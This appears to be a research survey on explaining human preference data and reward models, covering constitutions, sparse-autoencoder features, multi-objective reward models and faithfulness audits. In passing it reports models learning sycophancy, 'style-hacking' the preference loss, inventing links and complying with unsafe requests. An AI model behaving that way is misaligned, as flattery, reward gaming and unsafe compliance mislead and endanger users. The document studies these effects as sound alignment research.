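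It is hard to show that a constitution contains information about the annotators. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of general human preferences, GPT-4o agreed with people about equally often with and without a constitution. It already shared most of their preferences, so this comparison is weak evidence about the principles. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every label and generated a constitution from 65 pairs. On 65 new pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels with this constitution and 27% without one. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so a constitution that one model can use may be useless to another.

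Researchers can also use the method to look for biases across datasets. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 preferences. Choosing the response with a numbered list matched the recorded preference in 73% of the AlpacaEval pairs where that principle applied, 72% in PRISM and 62% in Chatbot Arena. Choosing neutrality over information matched it 58% of the time in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena. A developer who combined PRISM and Chatbot Arena might therefore see no clear preference about neutrality.

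Principles alone don't determine a choice, because they can conflict. Suppose a constitution favors responses that are truthful, friendly and include practical tips. In the pasta example, a majority vote picks response B by two principles to one, while a judge that gives truthfulness the most weight picks A. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared these two ways of applying the same principles and found that they agreed only 73% of the time. Reproducing a preference therefore requires the constitution, the model that reads it and the rule for combining its principles.

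### From reasons to named directions

Wojtowicz and colleagues combine proposed properties with regression, and their method produces both names and weights. In *From Weights to Words*, they first build a set of properties for a subject such as films, without using any human choices:

1. **Sampling.** The method picks 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. **Reasons.** A language model writes five reasons why someone might choose each option, which gives about 1,000 reasons in total.
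3. **Properties.** The model groups the reasons into roughly 50 themes, then condenses these into 10 or 15 properties. Each has a name and a description of its low and high ends. For films, "humor intensity" runs from "not humorous" to "very humorous".
4. **Scores.** The model compares pairs of options on each property, with about 30 comparisons per option. It judges each pair in both orders, and the method keeps only consistent answers. A Bradley–Terry model turns them into a score for every option.
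5. **Directions.** A regression finds the direction in the text encoder's 4,096-number representation that best predicts each property's scores.

A new choice between two films can then be written as ten numbers, each the difference between the films along one direction. If the first film scores 2 points higher on humour and 1 point lower on suspense, a person who gives these properties weights of 0.5 and 0.2 would choose it with probability σ(0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1) = 0.69.

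Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two *preregistered* experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses before collecting the data. In one, 450 people chose the more ethical or understandable action in moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people chose which film they would rather watch. Everyone made 20 choices. A third only made choices, while the others also saw three inferences after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". Half of the people who saw inferences could confirm or remove each one, and the rest could move it along a five-step scale.

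The edits influence the weights through an extra term in the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(choice) + (λ/2) × |w|² + (μ/2) × |w − w₀|²

Here w is the list of weights, w₀ contains the weights implied by the edits, λ keeps all the weights small, and μ determines how much the edits count compared with the choices. To measure accuracy, the researchers left out one choice at a time and predicted it from the person's other 19. They set λ and μ using data from other participants.

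| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named directions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding edits that confirm or remove inferences | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding edits on a five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the −0.7. Edits helped most when people had made only a few choices. Their benefit also depends on careful tuning of λ and μ. With the values the website used during the experiments, the gains from edits fell to between 0.1 and 1.8 points, and only the largest was clearly above zero.

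Random directions are a weak comparison because they ignore how the options differ. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried the ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most. The named directions predicted choices better for dilemmas and about equally well for films. Restricting the model to properties that people can read therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but for films the improvement over random directions didn't depend on the names.

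The results for chatbot responses are much weaker. The named properties covered 6% of the variance in how responses differed, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. This is variance in the text encoder's representation, not in people's choices. The best 15 unnamed directions would have covered about 43%, which rules out the explanation that responses vary in too many ways for 15 properties to describe.

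The named properties for responses also overlapped more. On a scale where 1 means that a property is unrelated to the others, they averaged 0.54, compared with at least 0.83 in the other three domains. The list included conciseness, efficiency and clarity, which are hard to separate. Some of the unexplained variance may not matter, because the calculation compares responses drawn at random from the collection. If those responses answered different questions, much of the difference between them would be in subject matter, which is irrelevant to someone comparing two answers to the same question. The collection contained only 50 responses, and no participants chose between them, so the experiments don't show whether the method would explain the preferences used to train chatbots.

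### Omitted properties, false causes and plausible stories

Every method here can credit a listed property with the effect of an unlisted one. To gauge this risk, Sharma and colleagues left out each property in turn and refitted the regression. Agreement with the user remained one of the strongest predictors, though assertiveness sometimes overtook it. This check covers only omitted properties that resemble the listed ones, and the validity of the user's claim was a different kind of property. Findeis and colleagues used several prompts to get a wider range of principles, including negative ones, but a language model can still miss something that people care about. Another approach doesn't depend on such a list because it learns features from the responses before anyone names them.

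Correlated properties are easier to detect. Sharma and colleagues combined agreement with stated beliefs and with implied beliefs into one effect, because the regression couldn't separate them reliably. They also refitted the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and found similar results. Go and colleagues reworded the descriptions of their properties and found that the picks were of similar quality, but they report no coefficients for the reworded version, so the test doesn't show whether the explanation stayed the same.

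None of these checks shows that a property caused a choice. Findeis and colleagues say so, and their software displays a warning whenever it generates a constitution. Oprea and Bâra leave causal methods to future work. Stronger evidence requires changing the responses, as Sharma and colleagues did in a separate test with 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, though the false response still won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Much of the original 95% therefore came from the missing explanation rather than a preference for agreement. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

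An explanation can also seem convincing without being accurate. Language models are good at writing plausible reasons, but Findeis and colleagues showed that these are unreliable unless tested. When they skipped the steps that test and filter the principles, performance fell on every dataset, and on reversed labels it was no better than chance. Li and colleagues found that annotators respond to plausibility, which the paper defines as sounding right "regardless of truth". They used several judges to reduce the influence of any one model's biases, but the judges could share a bias toward convincing text.

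People's approval of an explanation isn't a reliable test either. The film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy and approval separately. Letting participants confirm or remove inferences didn't improve predictions, yet participants clearly preferred the summaries that included their edits. They may just have recognised what they had told the system.

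## Explaining preference data with features learned from the data

An algorithm can search for the ways in which paired responses usually differ, rather than start from a list of properties. The differences it finds are named afterwards. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this "bottom-up" labelling, in contrast to their own method, which starts from reasons stated in words.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied the bottom-up approach to seven public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, votes from LMArena (a later name for Chatbot Arena) and Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. The method, WIMHF, has three steps.

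### From differences to named features

WIMHF begins with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It subtracts response B's embedding from response A's, which leaves 1,536 numbers that a person can't read. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network, rewrites these numbers as 32 features and then tries to rebuild the original difference from them:

features = encoder(embedding of A − embedding of B)

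loss = |actual difference − difference rebuilt from the features|²

The network can use only about four features per pair. In a batch of 100 pairs, it keeps the 400 strongest feature values and sets the other 2,800 to zero, so each feature has to account for a clear difference in a limited number of pairs. A value's sign shows which response has more of the feature. For the pasta pair, the values might be −1.9 for complimenting the user and −1.2 for adding practical tips, with almost all the others at zero. Both are negative because B does more of each.

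The features are still unnamed, so in the second step a language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". A second model reads 300 other pairs and judges which response fits the description better. WIMHF keeps the description if these judgments correlate with the feature's values more strongly than chance would explain. On average, 19.6 of the 32 descriptions pass.

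This test is lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average correlation across all features was 0.33. A description can pass and still miss much of what the feature responds to. Movva and colleagues treat descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values before drawing conclusions.

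The third step brings in people's choices. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates

log-odds of choosing A = α + β × feature + γ × difference in length

The length term stops a feature from getting credit just because longer responses have more of it. The regression doesn't hold the other 31 features constant, though, so two features that usually occur together can both get credit for the same choices.

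### What a dataset can measure

The first two steps, which don't use annotators' choices, identify a dataset's *measurable preferences*, the features on which its paired responses differ. The third step identifies its *expressed preferences*, the features that predict which response annotators chose. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, the dataset can't show whether annotators prefer secular or traditional values, however many take part.

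PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values, but the datasets can measure different preferences. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment prompted one model for four responses with diverse values. These responses are similar in style but differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget travel.

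A developer can run this check before paying anyone to label the responses. It is just as useful for property labels, because if all the responses are rated equally traditional, the developer can't learn anything about preferences from that rating.

### What annotators preferred

The table shows some of the expressed preferences. The effect is the difference in predicted win rate between responses with more of the feature and equally long responses with less of it.

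| Dataset | Feature | Effect on win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |
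| Reddit | Gives a witty one-liner instead of advice | +3 points | 11% |

A 31-point gap means the refusing response wins about 35% of the time and the other response about 65%. Movva and colleagues read pairs with large values of this feature and found that most of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, while the preferred responses often contained unsafe content.

Community Alignment's annotators may have disliked sustainability advice because it was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked, as it was in the examples. A general dislike of environmental advice seems less likely, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. WIMHF compares only the responses, so it can't distinguish a dislike of sustainability from a dislike of irrelevant advice. A reward model could also conflate the two and penalise environmental advice when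 a user asks for it.

To compare datasets, the researchers had one language model judge the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Several features were favored in one dataset and disfavored in another. For example, flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets, and standard preference training cannot represent the disagreement.

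### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues measured predictions by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a pair in which people chose A than to one in which they chose B. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets, WIMHF's features averaged 0.672 and a conventional reward model averaged 0.766. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so an explanation built from them leaves out most of what is predictable about HH-RLHF's labels.

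Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing, and WIMHF did not use these explanations. A language model compared 5,000 of them with the four features active in the same pair and found at least one match for 60.4%. With four inactive features chosen at random, it found a match for 33.3%. The difference is good evidence that the features relate to annotators' reasons, but many feature descriptions are general enough to match by chance.

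The researchers also compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to propose principles. They took ten features or principles from each method on each of five datasets. After controlling for length and the method's other features, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference for unsafe responses in LMArena, but it found broader principles, such as creativity and clarity. With both sets in one regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each method found things the other didn't. Counting significant features favours methods whose features are specific and overlap little, and doesn't show which method explains more of people's choices.

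Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features correlate with annotators' choices but may not have caused them. They add that a model can learn a feature from the data either way. Developers therefore have good reason to care about the correlations, even though these don't establish what annotators valued.

### Acting on a feature

Changing the labels gives stronger evidence than a regression. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 1,000 of the LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, then retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing gets 25%). Its accuracy on the other questions changed by no more than the margin of error.

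Random label errors would only have moved the score towards 25%, so this is good evidence that the feature identifies pairs that affect how the reward model scores responses to unsafe requests. The developer needed no new human labels to find them. But the retrained model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers didn't train a policy with it.

The same swap changed LMArena's chatbot rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

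Features can also show where people differ. In Community Alignment, most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but this preference varied far more between people than any other, and an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each annotator their own weight on this feature, learned from 16 of their conversations, raised AUC by 1.1%. The gain is small, but this method lets a developer personalise layout without also adapting to each user's politics. That is hard to guarantee with a reward model that doesn't separate the two.

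### Features that people can read and features that predict

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) used the same kind of autoencoder to study language-model judges. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between responses in 27,734 pairs, then compared several ways of finding 32 features. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1's choices.

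| Source of the features | Features with a valid description | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Response differences, principal components | 4 | 0.63 |
| Response differences, sparse autoencoder | 18 | 0.61 |
| Network trained on the choices, principal components | 0–4 | 0.81 |
| Network trained on the choices, sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 |

*Principal component analysis* finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Almost every pair has a nonzero value on every component, so a single component can mix compliments, length and tone. An autoencoder limited to four features per pair is more likely to separate them.

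The human-readable features missed much of what determined the judge's choices. Part of the gap may arise because the network in the last two rows received the prompt as well as the responses. The readable features still showed that all three judges favoured concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the reverse. GPT-5.1 also chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. A developer who replaces human labels with a judge's labels may train those preferences into the policy.

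### Principal components as reward models

Principal components can be useful for adapting a reward model to different tastes, even though they are hard to name. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) subtracted the embeddings of rejected responses from those of chosen responses in 550,000 pairs, and treated each principal component of these differences as a separate reward model. They call these models Decomposed Reward Models.

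To adapt to a new user, the method tests each component on a few of the user's choices and gives more weight to those with a lower Bradley–Terry loss:

weight of component i = exp(−loss i) / Σ exp(−loss j)

With two components and losses of 0.3 and 0.9, the weights are 0.65 and 0.35. No network needs retraining.

Luo and colleagues justify the method by arguing that preference training and principal component analysis lead to similar directions, but the argument doesn't work. It first shifts the differences so that they average zero, which removes the information about how chosen responses differ from rejected ones on average. For small score differences s, the slope of log σ(s) is about 1/2 − s/4. If C is the covariance matrix of the differences, w the learned direction and λ > 0 the penalty on its size, the condition for the best w becomes

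−Cw/4 − 2λw = 0

A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0, which represents no preference. The paper's derivation does not show this because it leaves the sign of the constant, −1/4, unspecified. The case for the method therefore depends on its test results.

Those results are good, but less specific to principal components than they first appear. The table shows accuracy on five kinds of preference, including humour and scientific rigour, after adapting to five examples of each. For random directions, it shows the better of two versions the researchers tried.

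| Base reward model | One overall score | Random directions | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |

With Gemma, random directions produced 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained, so most of the benefit came from having many directions to reweight. With Llama, they produced only 3.1 of 8.7 points. The "users" in this test were categories of preference rather than people, and people's tastes are likely to be less uniform.

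Some components clearly track recognisable preferences. One of Gemma's components scored 96.4% on humour, compared with 69.0% for the overall score. Picking the best of 100 components on about 80 examples inflates this figure, but if all the components performed at chance, the best would reach only about 64%. The same component was also among the best for user-friendliness, so calling it "humour" would be misleading. Luo and colleagues didn't examine each component by hand, and warn that some could capture harmful preferences.

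### Separating shared from individual preferences

A set of directions learned from many people can mix what most of them want with what only some want. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two by giving every user the same starting weights and adding a personal correction:

reward for user u = embedding · V(w + δ(u))

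V contains a small number of learned directions, w contains the weights that all users share, and δ(u) contains user u's corrections to those weights. If the shared weight on a direction is 1 and a user's correction is −1.5, that user's weight is −0.5, so the model penalises for this user what it rewards for others. An earlier method, LoRe, allows only positive weights, which makes such opposite preferences harder to represent.

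The individual directions in V have no fixed meaning. Doubling every direction and halving every weight gives the same rewards, and so does mixing the directions and adjusting the weights to compensate. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the combined directions, Vw for the population and V(w + δ(u)) for a user.

On Community Alignment, the method predicted choices about three percentage points more accurately than the reward model it started from. Setting every personal correction to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.07 points, with a spread of 0.19 between runs. The corrections did not improve accuracy even for users with over 200 labelled pairs, and they reduced it by 1.2 points for new users with five pairs each. On PRISM, the corrections gave no reliable benefit.

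This could mean that the method can't find individual preferences, so the researchers tested it on preferences they had planted. With artificial users who often wanted opposite things, a user's own direction predicted choices correctly 91% of the time, compared with 52% for one shared by everyone. Planting opposing preferences in PRISM's embeddings raised accuracy from 54% to about 83%. So the method can find strong differences, but it could still miss weaker ones. One of these is probably the preference for paragraphs, which Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment by testing one feature at a time. Even then, it improved predictions very little.

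Naming the shared direction was difficult. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of texts that differed in one quality, such as confidence, and used the average difference between their embeddings as the direction for that quality. They repeated this with another language model and the same prompts. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the two versions of a quality agreed at 0.67 on average. For repetition, it was −0.25, a weak relation with the opposite sign, although each model's own texts gave consistent results. The shared direction's similarity to any of these qualities was at most about 0.08, so the names depend heavily on which model wrote the texts.

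The researchers also found a feature that predicted choices because of a formatting error. LoRe's released code stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, so brackets and quotation marks showed which response had been rejected. Accuracy fell from about 98% to 59% after they corrected the error.

### Following features through training

Features in the data matter only if training passes them on to the policy. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, studied this by freezing two Gemma 2 models and training only a small adapter, which raises or lowers sparse-autoencoder features in one layer as the model generates text. A language model had already described these features, so the researchers could sort them into groups such as style (formatting and punctuation) and alignment (honesty, safety and ethics).

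The adapter learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled preferences. To see which changes mattered, Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's control of one group of features at a time and measured the preference loss, where lower is better.

| Adapter | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

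Style features reduced the loss much more. The researchers call this "style-hacking" and suggest that preference training rewards presentation as a substitute for quality.

The experiment shows what this adapter learned, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended responses, the adapter lowered the 9B model's win rate from 34.7% to 0.2%. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.7% to zero, while a fully trained version scored 77.8%. Unlike full training, the adapter had reduced the loss in a way that ruined the responses. Training a new adapter without style features raised the win rate only to 5.6% and the mathematics score to 18.6%, so style features caused some of the damage but not most of it.

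Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, left training unrestricted and tested whether features in the data predicted the effects of training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their sparse autoencoder analysed the model's internal representations rather than text embeddings.

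They grouped related features and compared chosen with rejected responses in different parts of the data:

signal = average (chosen − rejected) inside a group of pairs − the same average outside it

Suppose the share of responses that contain flattery is 30 percentage points higher among chosen responses than rejected ones for physics questions, but only 5 points higher for other questions. The signal is the difference, 25 points, which suggests that training will teach the model to flatter people who ask about physics.

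The researchers analysed the data in two ways. One starts from features of the responses and finds where in the dataset the preference labels favour them. Its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much features changed after training. The other starts from a type of prompt, as in the physics example, and its predictions accounted for 58%. Many of those prompt types made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effect on the model was small. Both analyses were tested much more directly than by predicting held-out choices, because their predictions were compared with what the trained model wrote.

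Several predictions concerned undesirable behaviour. Dolci contained pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after training. It also became more sycophantic about physics and invented more web links on sensitive topics.

### Changing what the model learns

Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to keep a policy from learning an unwanted feature:

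- **Data filtering** removes the examples or words that contain it.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the feature from the reward.
- **Activation steering** adds the feature to the model's internal representation during training, so that the model has less reason to learn it.
- **Inoculation prompting** asks for the feature in the training prompt, so that the model can treat it as part of the request, and then drops the request after training.

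Reward shaping uses the formula

new reward = reward − λ × feature score

Suppose a response full of bold text has a reward of 2.0 and a feature score of 1.5, while a plain one has a reward of 1.4 and a feature score of 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the new rewards are 1.25 and 1.35, so the plain response now scores higher.

All four methods reduced traits planted in the training data, such as a habit of mentioning goblins, though word-level filtering worked less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence. The methods' results differed more on problems Dolci already had. Word-level filtering and reward shaping worked best overall against excessive formatting, but using them to reduce one habit, such as bold text, usually reduced emojis and tables too. Using sparse-autoencoder features caused fewer of these side effects but also removed less of the formatting.

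For safety, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Increasing λ made the models refuse more harmful requests. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

Narrower behaviours were harder to change. The best method reduced physics sycophancy, questionable fan fiction, invented links and recognition of benchmark questions on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Filtering out the fan-fiction pairs did not stop the model from writing more questionable fan fiction, possibly because an earlier stage of training contained many more examples. A model can therefore still show an unwanted behaviour after a developer finds and removes the corresponding pattern in the preference data.

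### Compared with labelling properties from the start

The main advantage of learned features over a rubric, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, is that nobody has to anticipate them. Few people would have thought to write a criterion about flattery in physics answers. The methods also work on data that developers already have. An outsider can apply WIMHF to a public dataset of overall preferences, which makes the training data more transparent even if the developer never recorded any properties.

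Learned features are much less useful for assessing accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because correctness could dominate people's choices on those questions and text embeddings are unlikely to represent it. For the pasta pair, WIMHF might detect the compliment and the cooking tip but miss the false claim that pasta cooks faster. An annotator asked to check the facts could catch that claim, although annotators also miss many errors, especially in assertive responses.

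Researchers also define a property label before anyone applies it. Annotators may interpret the definition differently, but researchers can measure how often they agree and rewrite the instructions. Researchers define a learned feature only after finding it, and the evidence on naming is mixed. Sparse autoencoders produce many more usable names than principal components do, but a name can pass WIMHF's test with a low correlation, and the direction found for a quality can change depending on which model wrote the examples.

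Learned features don't solve the identification problem either. To estimate what people value, developers still need responses that have one correlated property without the other, as they do with property labels.

Developers can combine the approaches by using learned features to decide what to label. After finding the penalty on sustainability advice, for instance, a developer could collect new response pairs, with such advice relevant to half of the prompts, and ask annotators to rate its relevance separately from their overall preference. This would cost far less than paying annotators to rate every response on every property, and it would test an explanation that the original data can't confirm.

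## Audits: do a reward model's named parts mean what they say

A reward model doesn't necessarily rely on a pattern just because the pattern appears in the preference data it was trained on. Some developers therefore build reward models that calculate each score from named parts. For the pasta question, the part scores might indicate that response B lost mainly on correctness. That explanation is reliable only if the part called "correctness" actually measures correctness.

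### Nineteen named outputs

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced ArmoRM, which predicts properties and then weighs them, much as a concept bottleneck model does. Its weights change with the prompt. Training has two steps:

1. **Outputs.** The researchers froze a reward model that had already learned from overall preferences, and added a layer with 19 outputs. Each output learns to predict one kind of rating, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. The ratings come from eight datasets.
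2. **Weights.** A small *gating network* reads the prompt and produces 19 weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. It learns from overall preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the outputs stay fixed.

Changing the weights makes sense because safety matters a great deal for some prompts and hardly at all for a maths problem. But most of the outputs rise with verbosity, and weights that can't be negative can't correct for this. ArmoRM therefore subtracts some verbosity from each output:

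adjusted output = output − λ × verbosity output

score = Σ weight(k, prompt) × adjusted output k

Each output has its own λ, which makes its rank correlation with verbosity zero on UltraFeedback. In an invented calculation for the pasta pair, suppose the verbosity output is 1 for response A and 2 for B, and only three outputs have much weight:

| Output | Weight | λ | A, before and after | B, before and after | Share of the gap |
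|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 → 3.8 | 1 → 0.6 | 1.92 |
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 → 2.5 | 2 → 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Coherence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 → 3.9 | 4 → 3.8 | 0.01 |
| Total score | | | 3.42 | 1.04 | 2.38 |

Correctness seems to account for 1.92 of the gap, but 0.12 of that is the penalty for B's extra verbosity. The penalty totals 0.28 across all three rows, although the table has no row for it.

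ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat comparisons and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on easier chat. ArmoRM's training also used additional datasets, so the named outputs may not account for all of the gain. RewardBench tests overall choices, so it can't show whether the output called "honesty" measures honesty.

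### Choosing which property labels to buy

In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) criticise ArmoRM because its developers didn't evaluate its outputs separately. They also object that some of its properties have repeated definitions and that its ratings come from different datasets. Their own model uses ten properties and, like ArmoRM, weights them according to the prompt.

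Labelling every property of every pair is expensive, so the model picks individual questions, such as which response in a particular pair is more coherent. It looks for the largest *expected information gain*:

gain = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the predictions

Suppose two plausible versions of the model both give response A a 50% chance of being more coherent. Their average prediction is as uncertain as each individual prediction, so the information gain from a label is zero, and the pair is probably a close call. If one version gives A a 90% chance and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the gain is 0.53 bits, because a label would help show which version is wrong.

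This strategy improved the property predictions faster than collecting labels at random, but accuracy on overall preferences was about the same for every strategy. Laguna and colleagues don't compare the model with an ordinary reward model, so their results don't show how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy, if at all. Their test also couldn't have revealed a large reduction. A language model supplied the property labels, and the researchers calculated the overall preferences as a weighted sum of them, so no preference depended on anything outside the list.

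### Building learned features into the score

SARM avoids property labels altogether. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, first train a sparse autoencoder on the internal representation halfway through a Llama 3 model, using general text. They then discard the model's later layers and calculate the reward directly from the autoencoder's features:

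reward = Σ weight(i) × feature(i)

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this gives about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 can be active for any response. The weights are the same for every prompt and come from ordinary training on preference pairs. GPT-4o then names each feature based on texts that activate it.

The resulting model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model, and 66.5 for ArmoRM. Replacing the autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features helped accuracy.

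The names are less convincing. A feature named "ethical considerations" has a positive weight, but one text that activates it is a stock closing line inviting further questions. In the version Zhang, Shi and colleagues published in 2026, the examples for a "compliment" feature are advice to commend someone in a letter and a remark that cities receive praise. Neither text compliments the user, so the feature might not activate on the compliment at the start of response B. A "profanity" feature also activates on a text in which someone has decided to stop swearing. These features seem to track a subject rather than a behaviour, which matters if a developer wants to penalise the behaviour.

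In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use fewer features. They train a small network on 256 of them, 128 that are more common in preferred responses and 128 that are more common in rejected ones. With about 1,000 labelled examples per task, on truthfulness SparseRM was the most accurate reward model they tested, and it beat most of the others on two safety datasets. It trained fewer than 1% as many parameters. But the network has a hidden layer that can mix the features, so unlike SARM, it has no single weight showing how much each feature counts.

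### Faithfulness and leakage

A named part is *faithful* if it responds to its property and no other, and if changing it changes the score as claimed. The arithmetic of a weighted sum guarantees the second condition. In the ArmoRM example, raising the adjusted correctness output by 1 always raises the total by 0.6. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that correcting the false sentence would raise the correctness output, or that deleting the compliment would leave that output unchanged.

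A named output can become unfaithful through *concept leakage*, which means it carries information that its name doesn't cover. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the final decision from leakage between properties. Early in training, its classifier's output for "athletic performance" varied with the category the model was about to predict. In the paper's experiments, adding a penalty for leakage about the decision helped reduce that leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 and also substantially reduced leakage between properties.

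Leakage can happen because the final step is too simple. For example, a weighted sum can't reward detail only in correct answers, but joint training can make the "detail" output fall whenever an answer is wrong. This improves the model's predictions, but the output no longer measures detail.

ArmoRM's property outputs have some protection from leakage, since they learn only from ratings and stay fixed while the gating network learns from preferences. Laguna and colleagues train both parts together, so preferences can reshape their property outputs, and they acknowledge that bottleneck models are prone to leakage. But ArmoRM can still have this problem, because an output that predicts annotators' correctness ratings well will reproduce any halo effect in them. All 19 outputs also use the same internal representation, which earlier training had shaped to predict overall preference.

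High accuracy on held-out ratings doesn't show that a property output measures the property it is named for. Zhang and colleagues, whose reward model has property outputs alongside an overall one, base their theory on the assumption that better responses usually improve several properties at once. Where that holds, an output that tracks general quality can predict ratings of correctness, coherence and helpfulness reasonably well.

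### Editing responses to test a score

A language model can edit a response to test whether one property affects the response's score, but the edit often changes other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* using film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel.

In one case, the original review had a reward of −7.6. The rewrite, which began with a consonant, had a reward of −5.6. A simple comparison would conclude that starting with a vowel costs 2 points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. RATE therefore asks for a second rewrite that restores the original property and compares the two rewrites:

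effect = average (reward with the property − reward without it), using rewritten text on both sides

The second rewrite began with a vowel again, had no typos and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero.

Reber and colleagues rewrote responses from HH-RLHF to reverse their sentiment, then rewrote them again to restore it. ArmoRM's scores for the twice-rewritten responses had a different distribution from its scores for the originals, so relying on single rewrites would have given a misleading picture of what ArmoRM rewards. Across several other reward models, the estimated effects of length were much smaller with RATE than with a plain comparison of long and short responses, which suggests that some reports of length bias are exaggerated.

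RATE assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the property under test. The first assumption can fail. Adding technical detail usually lengthens a response and removing it usually shortens it, so a second rewrite wouldn't cancel the effect of length.

*Reward Auditor* (2025) checks whether reward models remain confident in their choices when a prompt or response changes in form. On chat questions, ArmoRM's confidence fell significantly under two of ten kinds of change. This is a reason to doubt that ArmoRM's score depends only on substance, but it doesn't show which of the model's 19 outputs changed.

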